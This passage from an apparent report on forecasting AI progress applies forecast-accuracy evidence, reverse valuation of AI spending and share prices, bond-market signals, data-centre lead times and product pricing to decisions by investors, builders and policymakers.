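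*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score from assigning every country the frequency that later occurred, which no forecaster could have known.

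| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but they still beat the base rate at 25 years. Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons to the countries that did so within 25 years, and a 9% chance to those that didn't.

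This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about forecasting AI. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period, and they deliberately chose events that change slowly, whereas AI progress has been neither slow nor calm by most measures.

Their study also tested whether people raise their risk estimates correctly for longer periods. An event with a chance f of happening each year has a 1 − (1 − f)^T chance of happening at least once in T years. Most people who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little. Planners could easily make the same mistake about trends. If an AI trend has a 10% chance of changing in any one year, it has a 65% chance of changing at least once in ten years.

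*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' and statistical models' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with the actual costs. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against assuming that models are always more accurate.

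Experts and models both expected higher costs than occurred for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Six technologies affected by the same change don't provide six independent tests. AI forecasts have the same weakness, because a shortage of chips or a breakthrough in automated research would affect many of them at once.

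Long-range expert forecasts can also change a lot after five years of new data. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015.

Asking experts to describe a technology may work better than asking them to predict its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The researchers then project its costs using cost trends from technologies with similar traits. When they tested this on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method needs comparable technologies, which may be hard to find for AI.

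### Setting a usable horizon

A planner can turn this evidence into a range in four steps. The data-centre firm, for example, needs to know how much more work new machines will do per dollar than the servers it buys today. We assume the firm can repay its loan as long as new machines do no more than ten times as much per dollar.

1. **Hindcast the method.** Test it from every past date the data allow, and borrow K from similar technologies if the record is short. Epoch AI's rate of 1.49× a year for chip performance per dollar rests on data since 2023, so m is about 3. For technologies that improve this fast, Farmer and Lafond's data suggest a K of about 0.3.

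2. **Set the noise range.** After three years, the central forecast is that new machines do 3.3 times as much per dollar. The typical error factor is 2.1, which gives a range of 1.6 to 6.9 times. After four years the range is 2 to 12 times.

3. **Add at least one break in each direction.** The firm could use 1.3× a year as its slow case, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, and an assumed 2× as its fast case. Each needs its own noise range, but with a variance of only K²τ, because the firm has assumed the trend and not estimated it. In the fast case, the top of the range is 6.1 times after two years and 13.5 times after three.

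4. **Find the last year in which the whole range leads to the same decision.** With noise alone, the firm could rely on the forecast for three years, because the top of the range stays below ten. The fast case shortens this to two. Doubling the variance, to allow for shocks that persist, changes neither answer. From the third year, the range includes both repayment and default, so the forecast can't tell the firm whether the loan is safe.

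How far ahead a forecast can be used depends on the decision as well as the forecast. If the firm could repay its loan as long as new machines did no more than a hundred times as much per dollar, it could use the same forecast for five years.

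## How investors can test what prices already assume

Investors benefit from a forecast only if it is more accurate than the one already reflected in prices, whereas builders benefit from any accurate forecast of the machines they will compete against. If everyone expects an AI company's profits to grow tenfold, the share price already includes that growth, and a buyer who predicts it too will earn an ordinary return. An investor therefore has to work out what forecast the price reflects before deciding whether to disagree with it.

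Investors can use reverse valuation to work out what a price already assumes. The analyst starts with a company's price, or with the money already spent, and calculates the profits that would justify it, rather than forecasting profits and calculating what the company is worth.

### Working backwards from the spending

The capital recovery factor that gave the yearly cost of a data centre also works for the whole industry. With a 10% required return and a five-year asset life, the factor is 0.264. The $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend in 2026 must earn about $252 billion a year for five years, on top of running costs. The $1.5 trillion forecast for 2027 would add $396 billion a year, bringing the total to $648 billion.

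Revenue also has to cover electricity, salaries and research. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs, covering the two years of spending requires $1.3 trillion of revenue a year.

Only part of this revenue has to come from AI. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that AI servers will make up about 81% of the value of all servers in 2027, which is a rough guide to AI's share of the spending. A low estimate of that share, based on AI server sales in 2026, is 50%. The table shows the yearly revenue needed for different asset lives and AI shares.

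| Asset life | All spending | 81% for AI | 50% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.98 trillion | $1.60 trillion | $0.99 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.30 trillion | $1.05 trillion | $0.65 trillion |
| 7 years | $1.01 trillion | $0.82 trillion | $0.50 trillion |

Delays also raise the revenue needed later. If five-year equipment earns nothing in its first year, it has to earn 32% more in each of the other four. If it earns nothing for two years, it has to earn 84% more in each of the remaining three. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed late profits among the risks of AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

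Investors can use analysts' forecasts to estimate what share prices assume about later years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. An investor who expects spending growth to stop soon therefore agrees with the consensus, and has no reason to sell because of that expectation. Extending 60% growth to 2030 gives $6.3 trillion, about five times the consensus, although the two figures cover slightly different companies.

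Even under the flat forecast, the equipment bought from 2026 to 2030 would need $2.3 trillion of AI revenue in 2031, about 1.5% of the IMF's projection for world output. This uses the same assumptions, with 81% of the spending going to AI.

### AI revenue and the rules for counting it

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.95 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion at a yearly rate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. Together they make $118 billion, about a ninth of the $1.05 trillion in the middle of the table. Much of the 2027 equipment isn't running yet, so a fairer comparison today uses only the 2026 spending. That spending requires $409 billion in revenue, about 3.5 times the two companies' combined revenue.

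Neither comparison is exact. Cloud companies also earn money from their own AI products and from better advertising, which makes the real gap smaller. But equipment bought before 2026 also has to earn a return.

OpenAI's revenue figure depends on how it counts sales through partners. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the model's developer can report either $100 or $70.

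According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, investors treat annualized revenue as the clearest signal of demand. AI shares fell on the report of OpenAI's lower revenue (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The change matters less for the industry as a whole. Using $70 billion would raise the two companies' total to $138 billion, but the required revenue would still be more than seven times that. Shortening the asset life from five years to three has a much larger effect.

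Investors who add up revenue across the AI industry can count the same dollar twice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, and that all three resell its models. A dollar that a customer pays for Claude can therefore appear in Anthropic's revenue and again in a cloud company's when Anthropic pays for its servers. If Anthropic pays with money it raised from shareholders, that revenue doesn't reflect any customer demand. Investors can avoid both problems by counting only what final customers pay.

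Revenue is growing fast enough to close the gap, but only if the growth lasts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in one quarter. If the two companies' combined revenue doubles every year, it will reach $1.05 trillion near the end of 2029, when servers bought in 2026 will be about three years old.

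Profits are less certain than revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because it bought expensive compute on short contracts. Its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, excluding share-based pay and charitable charges. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. A commentary in Fortune (2026) estimates that competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is lowering the price of using AI by 30% to 50% a year.

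### Working backwards from a share price

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Suppose a buyer at that price wants to earn 10% a year for ten years, and Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares.

1. The company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ = $3.9 trillion in 2036.
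2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, profit must be $156 billion.
3. If Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, revenue must be about $620 billion.

Revenue would have to grow about 25% a year from its current level, far slower than it is growing now. With a 15% margin and a price of 20 times profit, it would have to grow 34% a year, to $1.3 trillion. New shares would raise both figures. Before the sale, Gerut (2026) made a similar argument in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* about a possible $2 trillion valuation.

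Banks more often value a new company by comparing it with others. According to a report carried by Euronext, a stock exchange operator, Anthropic's valuation depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Among the possible comparators the report lists, Palantir's shares cost 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and those of SpaceX and Cloudflare cost 41.6 times. Anthropic's cost about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic looks cheap next to them, but all four could be too expensive.

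If Anthropic meets the 2028 forecast, it will need to grow only about 16% a year after that to reach $620 billion. A buyer who expects only that the company will meet the forecast probably has no advantage over other buyers. A different view from theirs on growth after 2028, or on the 25% margin, would be more useful.

### What interest rates can reveal

Share prices mix expectations about AI with expectations about particular companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, and developed the idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Their test starts from the Ramsey formula:

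r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later. The last term, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If γ is 2, the rates are 5% and 21%.

People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income and have little reason to save, so lenders can charge higher interest rates. Expecting a catastrophe has a similar effect, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to the interest rate.

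Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

However, low rates are weak evidence against a moderate chance of very fast growth. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $41 and yields 3% if investors are certain of 2% growth throughout. If they are certain that growth will jump to 10% after ten years, the bond costs $8 and yields 8.3%. If they see a 10% chance of the jump, it costs $37 and yields 3.3%. Even a 50% chance raises the yield only to 4.7%, because most of the bond's value comes from the futures in which growth stays slow.

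Economists also dispute the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new goods worth waiting for, people might save more, which would lower rates. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could raise rates long before any breakthrough.

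The best direct evidence is in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026), which measures US government bond yields around 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Removing any one, two or three releases did not change the pattern.

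Yields fell on average, whereas the simplest version of the test predicts that they rise when investors expect faster growth. With γ at 2, the average fall would mean that investors had lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as that AI's gains may go to rich households that save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that AI improves the US government's expected finances and makes its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rise after releases of open-weight models, so an average over all releases could hide opposite reactions.

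Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody can yet convert the reaction into a growth forecast. The level of rates is even harder to interpret. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI could lower real rates for some years, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that borrowing to build data centres may be pushing them up. It also attributes higher yields partly to energy prices. The pension fund shouldn't buy or sell long bonds based on this test.

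### Warnings from lenders

A lender gets its money back with interest at best, so it has more reason than a shareholder to worry about what could go wrong. The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe government. A rough reading of it is

spread ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

If a bond's spread is 1.5 percentage points and lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the spread implies a 2.5% yearly chance of default. Lenders usually expect a lower chance than that, because part of the spread is payment for bearing risk.

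Spreads on corporate debt widened in late 2026. The broker Jefferies said in November that investors were becoming less willing to finance AI projects, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Its strategist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026, or at least pause. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) had forecast that the six largest cloud companies would spend more cash than they generated in both 2026 and 2027.

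The Bank of England's November 26 warning concerned the whole financial system. The Bank estimated that the large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*). The cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees to separate companies that own the data centres, which makes it hard to see who would bear a loss. A pension fund that reduces its AI shares may still be considerably exposed to AI through its bond funds.

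Such warnings are better at showing where losses would spread than when they will begin. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) called US share valuations close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. The large cloud companies then increased capital spending by 87% in 2026, according to Vanguard.

### Railways and fibre

In the 1840s, British investors correctly predicted that railways would transform travel. Between 1843 and 1850, the network grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000, and passenger numbers about tripled. Railway shares roughly doubled by 1845, then lost around two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies had built competing lines at high cost, and much of the benefit went to passengers and freight customers.

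American telecoms companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was actually doubling about once a year. Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so most of the new cable sat unused. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and the Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

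The Fortune commentary advises investors to look for what every participant in a new economy has to keep buying, and cites the network-equipment maker Cisco. Cisco was a good business, and its yearly revenue tripled between 2000 and 2025. But investors who bought its shares at the March 2000 peak had to wait until December 2025 for the price to recover.

AI investors have less time to be proved right than investors in rails and cables did. Rails and cables lasted for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply from failed companies and profit when demand arrived. If customers take five years to arrive, a server bought today will have to compete with much better machines.

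### The pension fund's holding

Trustees can combine the price test with this history to decide how much of the fund to hold in AI companies. Suppose shares bought at today's prices would return 10% a year if profits in 2036 matched the level implied by those prices. If profits are instead k times that level, and investors pay the same multiple of profit, the annual return is 1.1 × k^(1/10) − 1.

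The table uses illustrative values of k for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It splits rapid progress into two cases because better AI may enrich its makers or mainly their customers. The next column gives a price fall, taken from past falls, that the fund should be able to survive along the way. The last column gives the largest holding, which is 5% divided by that fall, assuming the fund can afford to lose 5% of its total assets on AI.

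| AI progress | Profits compared with price (k) | Return per year | Fall to survive | Largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | −2.5% | 78% (Nasdaq, 2000–2002) | 6.4% |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 7.6% | 47.5% (Nvidia, 2026) | 10.5% |
| Rapid, AI companies keep the gains | 2 | 17.9% | 47.5% (Nvidia, 2026) | 10.5% |
| Rapid, customers get the gains | 0.5 | 2.6% | 67% (railways, 1845–1850) | 7.5% |

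A 6.4% AI holding is acceptable in every case. Equable's count put the average AI holding of US state and local funds at 9% to 11%, and a fund with 10% in AI would lose 7.8% of its assets in a fall like the Nasdaq's. Trustees who can afford that loss could reasonably keep the larger holding. Selling all AI holdings is also risky, because the fund would have nothing to offset its losses if AI companies take profits from other firms it owns. In that case, a 6.4% holding that grows at 17.9% a year would be worth a third of today's whole fund by 2036, enough to offset large losses elsewhere.

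With the economists' probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, and rapid progress split evenly between its two cases, the average outcome is equivalent to a return of 5.7% a year. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% increases the return to just under 9%, still short of the required 10%. It reaches nearly 13% only if the trustees are also sure that AI companies will keep the gains. With these inputs, confidence in the technology alone doesn't justify a larger holding.

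Spending forecasts helped most with this decision because they showed how much revenue AI has to generate. Expert panels provided the probabilities, and past manias showed what losses to prepare for. Benchmarks and models of AI research mattered only because they affected the estimated chance of rapid progress. No framework could predict who would keep the gains, so the trustees need to watch company accounts and markets.

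They should agree on the rules for buying and selling in advance. If AI holdings return 17.9% a year and everything else 6%, a 6.4% holding grows to 8.6% of the fund in three years, so the fund has to sell some shares while they are still rising. After a crash, a fixed target would make it buy. Before buying, the trustees could check four signals:

- **Customer revenue.** OpenAI and Anthropic should have at least $236 billion of combined annualized revenue by late 2027, twice the current figure, counted by the same rules as today. If they fall short, the fund should not buy.
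- **Margins.** If revenue doubles but Anthropic's adjusted margin keeps falling from 15%, customers are probably getting most of the gains. The trustees should then lower k.
- **Credit.** If spreads widen further while the cloud companies still spend more cash than they generate, the fund should delay purchases and check its bond funds for the same borrowers.
- **Rental prices of old chips.** If four-year-old chips still rent for more than their running costs, a longer asset life becomes reasonable and the revenue requirement falls.

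## How builders can match commitments to lead times

A pension fund can sell its AI shares within days, but a firm that builds a data centre depends on its forecast until the site has paid for itself. The forecast has to cover the lead time, from deciding on a project to being able to use it, plus the years needed to recover the cost. If a site takes two years to build and its servers take another five to pay for themselves, the firm needs a forecast that holds for seven years, but its forecast of how fast rival machines will improve may hold for only two or three. Builders can narrow that gap by committing less money at a time and by spending first on things that keep their value.

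### Lead times by scale

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead times rise with the amount a lab invests in compute.

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
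| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new, cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because a mistake would cost too much. They fund one step, see what it earns and decide on the next, so longer lead times slow every later step. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times.

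The example was OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a cluster worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Epoch AI calculated that lengthening lead times would push the date back some five years, to about 2035. The delay is this long, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, because the added time accumulates. If a tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, each 2.2-fold step takes about four months longer than the one before (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34). The first step takes 1.3 years and the fifth takes 2.7, so five steps take ten years instead of five. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would put the date at about 2032.

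### Build times and delays in 2026

The predicted slowdown had not appeared a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's 3×. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, compared with roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025.

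Construction has also gone faster than expected. The October 2025 estimate had Meta's Hyperion site opening in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be running at large scale by January 2028. *Data center construction trends*, by SynMax, which sells satellite data, finds that the median opening date improved by five months in 2025 and that the largest campuses are no longer more likely to finish late than midsize ones. This is evidence against a year's delay per tenfold increase, at least for data centres. The estimated delay could still prove right because of new chip factories, which have the longest lead times in the table. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and think the shortage could move to chips.

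But a builder's wait often starts long before construction. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show work on the land, so its two-year figure for a gigawatt leaves out buying the site and applying for power. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the time from land purchase to a finished data centre at more than four years in some cases. In several metropolitan areas, a grid connection takes seven to ten years. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, so a firm that orders one on the day it breaks ground may finish the building before it has power.

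Estimates of how many projects are late vary widely. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could face delays, according to the data firm Sightline Climate. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an estimate of 30% to 50% from another firm, Currence. Both firms counted about 11 gigawatts with no sign of construction, so the second estimate may not be independent of the first. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis object that people who make such counts take speculative announcements at face value. Their own forecast for the sites that large North American cloud companies are building for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months.

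All three firms sell this kind of data, and the dispute is mostly about which projects to count. Currence's record for 2025 is more useful to builders. It shows that more than a quarter of the capacity expected that year missed its completion date.

Published completion dates for a single site can differ by years. Oracle told investors that its New Mexico campus for OpenAI would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the end of 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029. The campus needs a new gas pipeline, and faster construction can't resolve the pipeline's permitting problems. New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review.

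A firm that already has land, permits and a power supply can reasonably plan on a lead time of two to three years. A firm without them should allow at least four, and politics could lengthen that. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate that the US midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk.

### Assets that outlast the chips

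Of the $44 billion that a gigawatt costs, $30 billion goes on computing hardware, the part that wears out or falls behind first.

| Asset | Useful life | Use if AI demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About 3–7 years | Rental to other AI firms, probably at a low price |
| Building and cooling | Decades | Newer chips or ordinary cloud computing, after a refit |
| Transformers and generators | Decades | Resale, or electricity for the grid |
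| Land with a grid connection | No fixed limit | Sale or lease to any large electricity user |

A data centre's owner can rent out capacity it doesn't need. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as users of SpaceXAI's largest site. But these deals were made during a shortage. If demand fell, many owners would be trying to rent out chips at the same time.

Land with a grid connection is a safer asset, and some companies already make a business of selling or leasing it. On-site generation gets a data centre running sooner but may be harder to reuse, since a gas plant with no grid connection can't easily sell its power to anyone else. Sites that rely wholly or partly on on-site generation make up nearly half of the capacity Currence counted. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) warns that if firms adopt AI more slowly than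 expected, the result could be stranded assets, meaning equipment that loses its value before it has paid for itself.

The things that take builders longest to obtain are often the cheapest and most reusable. A firm can secure land and power years ahead and order the chips last, provided chipmakers can still deliver in about half a year. Chevron similarly ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the 20-year contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

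### One gigawatt, three choices

The data-centre firm can build the whole gigawatt now, build a quarter and pay for options to build the rest later, or rent computing power from other owners and resell it. The regret of a choice in a given scenario is how much less it earns than the best choice for that scenario.

The building costs are Epoch AI's. The other numbers are illustrative:

- A full gigawatt earns $15 billion a year after running costs if demand keeps growing fast, $10 billion if growth slows and $5 billion if demand falls. The chips last five years. The site is then worth $14 billion, $10 billion or $5 billion.
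- Options on the other three-quarters cost $1.6 billion, or 15% of what that part of the site would cost without chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10% to 15% to hold a place in the queue. The firm loses the money if it doesn't expand, and otherwise it counts towards the price.
- The firm decides on the rest when the first quarter opens, and expands only if demand is growing fast. The rest opens two years later and earns $12 billion a year per gigawatt instead of $15 billion, because rivals have opened sites in the meantime.
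- Renting and reselling a gigawatt earns $1 billion, $0.5 billion or nothing a year.

At a 10% required return, the net value of a full gigawatt is

3.791 × yearly income + 0.621 × later value of the site − 44

in billions of dollars. With fast growth that is 56.9 + 8.7 − 44 = 21.6. For the staged choice, the first quarter is worth 5.4. The remaining three-quarters are worth 7.6 when they open, or 6.3 after discounting for two years, which makes 11.7 in total. In the table, each cell gives the net value in billions of dollars, followed by the regret in brackets.

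| Choice | Demand keeps growing fast | Growth slows | Demand falls | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all of it | 21.6 (0) | 0.1 (1.8) | −21.9 (21.9) | 21.9 |
| Build a quarter, with options | 11.7 (9.9) | −1.5 (3.4) | −7.1 (7.1) | 9.9 |
| Rent | 3.8 (17.8) | 1.9 (0) | 0 (0) | 17.8 |

Building a quarter with options has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best choice in any of the three scenarios. If demand falls, it saves the firm $14.8 billion compared with building everything. If demand keeps growing fast, waiting costs $9.9 billion.

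Most of the benefit depends on the options. Without them, the firm would first have to find land and power, which would delay the second stage by at least two more years. If the stage's income had dropped to $9 billion a year per gigawatt by then, the expansion would no longer be worth building. Building a quarter without the options has a worst regret of $16.2 billion, hardly better than renting. With these numbers, the options are worth buying if the chance of fast growth is above about 20%.

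Minimising the worst regret ignores how likely each scenario is. If the firm gives fast growth a 40% chance and the others 30% each, all three choices are worth about $2.1 billion on average. Building everything has the best average if fast growth is more likely than that, and renting does if it is less likely. The main reason for staging is therefore that the firm might not survive a $22 billion loss. A company with plenty of cash and good evidence of demand could reasonably build everything.

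A contract with a customer could also change the answer. If it guaranteed the firm about $8.2 billion a year after running costs, regardless of demand, building everything would have the smallest worst regret. Such guarantees can be hard to get. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that Microsoft and the AI company G42 delayed a data centre in Kenya after talks with the government about guaranteed payments broke down. Customers' plans can also change, even after construction begins. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites the example of OpenAI pulling out of an expansion of its flagship site in Abilene, Texas.

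Anthropic is already one example of what waiting can cost. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic will probably suffer for having underestimated demand for compute. OpenAI benefits if investors believe this, but Anthropic's accounts show that it later bought expensive compute on short contracts. On the other hand, if the current trend holds, a firm that waits two years gets chips that do about 2.2 times as much per dollar. In the table, rental prices are assumed to fall just as fast, so the better chips bring no extra profit. If rental prices fell more slowly, waiting would cost less than $9.9 billion.

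Before expanding, the firm should check that the second stage can earn at least $9.3 billion a year per gigawatt, its break-even point. Signed contracts are better evidence of that than a forecast of AI's abilities.

### Products built on models that keep getting cheaper

Firms that build products on other companies' AI have short lead times, but their products can also lose their value before paying for themselves. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after AI first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

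Suppose a firm sells a service for checking contracts, and the AI costs $60 per customer per month at launch. If that cost falls by a factor f over the year at a steady rate, its average over the year is

starting cost × (1 − 1/f) / ln f

With f = 13 the average is $22, and with f = 4.7 it is $31. The firm could therefore charge $40 a month, lose money for the first two or three months and still cover its AI costs over the year. It shouldn't expect to keep charging $40 for long, though, because after a year at the faster rate a new competitor could offer the same service with AI costs of less than $5. Long fixed-price deals with AI suppliers are risky for the same reason.

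To get this saving, the firm has to keep testing new models and switching to them, because the 13-fold figure tracks the cheapest model that reaches the score. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that useful work also includes retries, checks and a person's approval, which probably get cheaper much more slowly. If each customer also needs $15 of human checking a month, the total falls from $75 to about $20 in a year, less than fourfold. Another reader pointed out that AI companies are selling at a loss, so part of the price fall could reverse.

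Estimates of how fast AI prices fall also depend heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than unit costs fall, so total spending keeps rising. A firm that offers unlimited use at a fixed price, or always uses the newest model, could pay more even as AI gets cheaper. It would be safer to include a set amount of use and charge for the rest.

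Better models can also make a product's features unnecessary. METR's 80% time horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% ones, so a task that AI now completes half the time should reach 80% success after 2.3 doublings. That takes about eight months at the rate METR reported in November. A firm that spends four months writing software just to correct the model's mistakes on such a task has perhaps four more months to earn back the cost. It may have longer on messy work, where progress seems slower.

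Exclusive access to a strong model doesn't protect a product for long either. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A firm's connections to customers' systems should last longer, and so should its records of which answers turned out to be right, because a better model can use both. When a new model comes out, the firm can test its product with each workaround switched off and delete any that no longer improve the results.

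Benchmark and price trends are therefore enough for most product decisions, which pay off within about a year. For the data centre, the most useful evidence was the record of compute growth, construction times and past forecast errors. Those errors showed that a forecast can justify only a small part of a seven-year commitment. Expert panels could help estimate the chance of each demand scenario. Models of AI research did not help the firm choose between building and renting.

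## How policymakers can write plans that change with the evidence

A finance ministry has to tax the same population and pay the same pensions whether AI progress stalls or accelerates. It has fewer ways to adjust than a data-centre firm, which can rent computing power instead of building if it doubts its forecast, or a pension fund, which can sell its shares. The ministry's plan therefore has to work reasonably well in very different futures, and should set out in advance what will change as evidence comes in.

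### Scenarios from the OECD and the UK

Scenario planners describe a few contrasting futures and check a plan against each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, presents scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. The scenarios draw on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolations of the length of task AI can complete.

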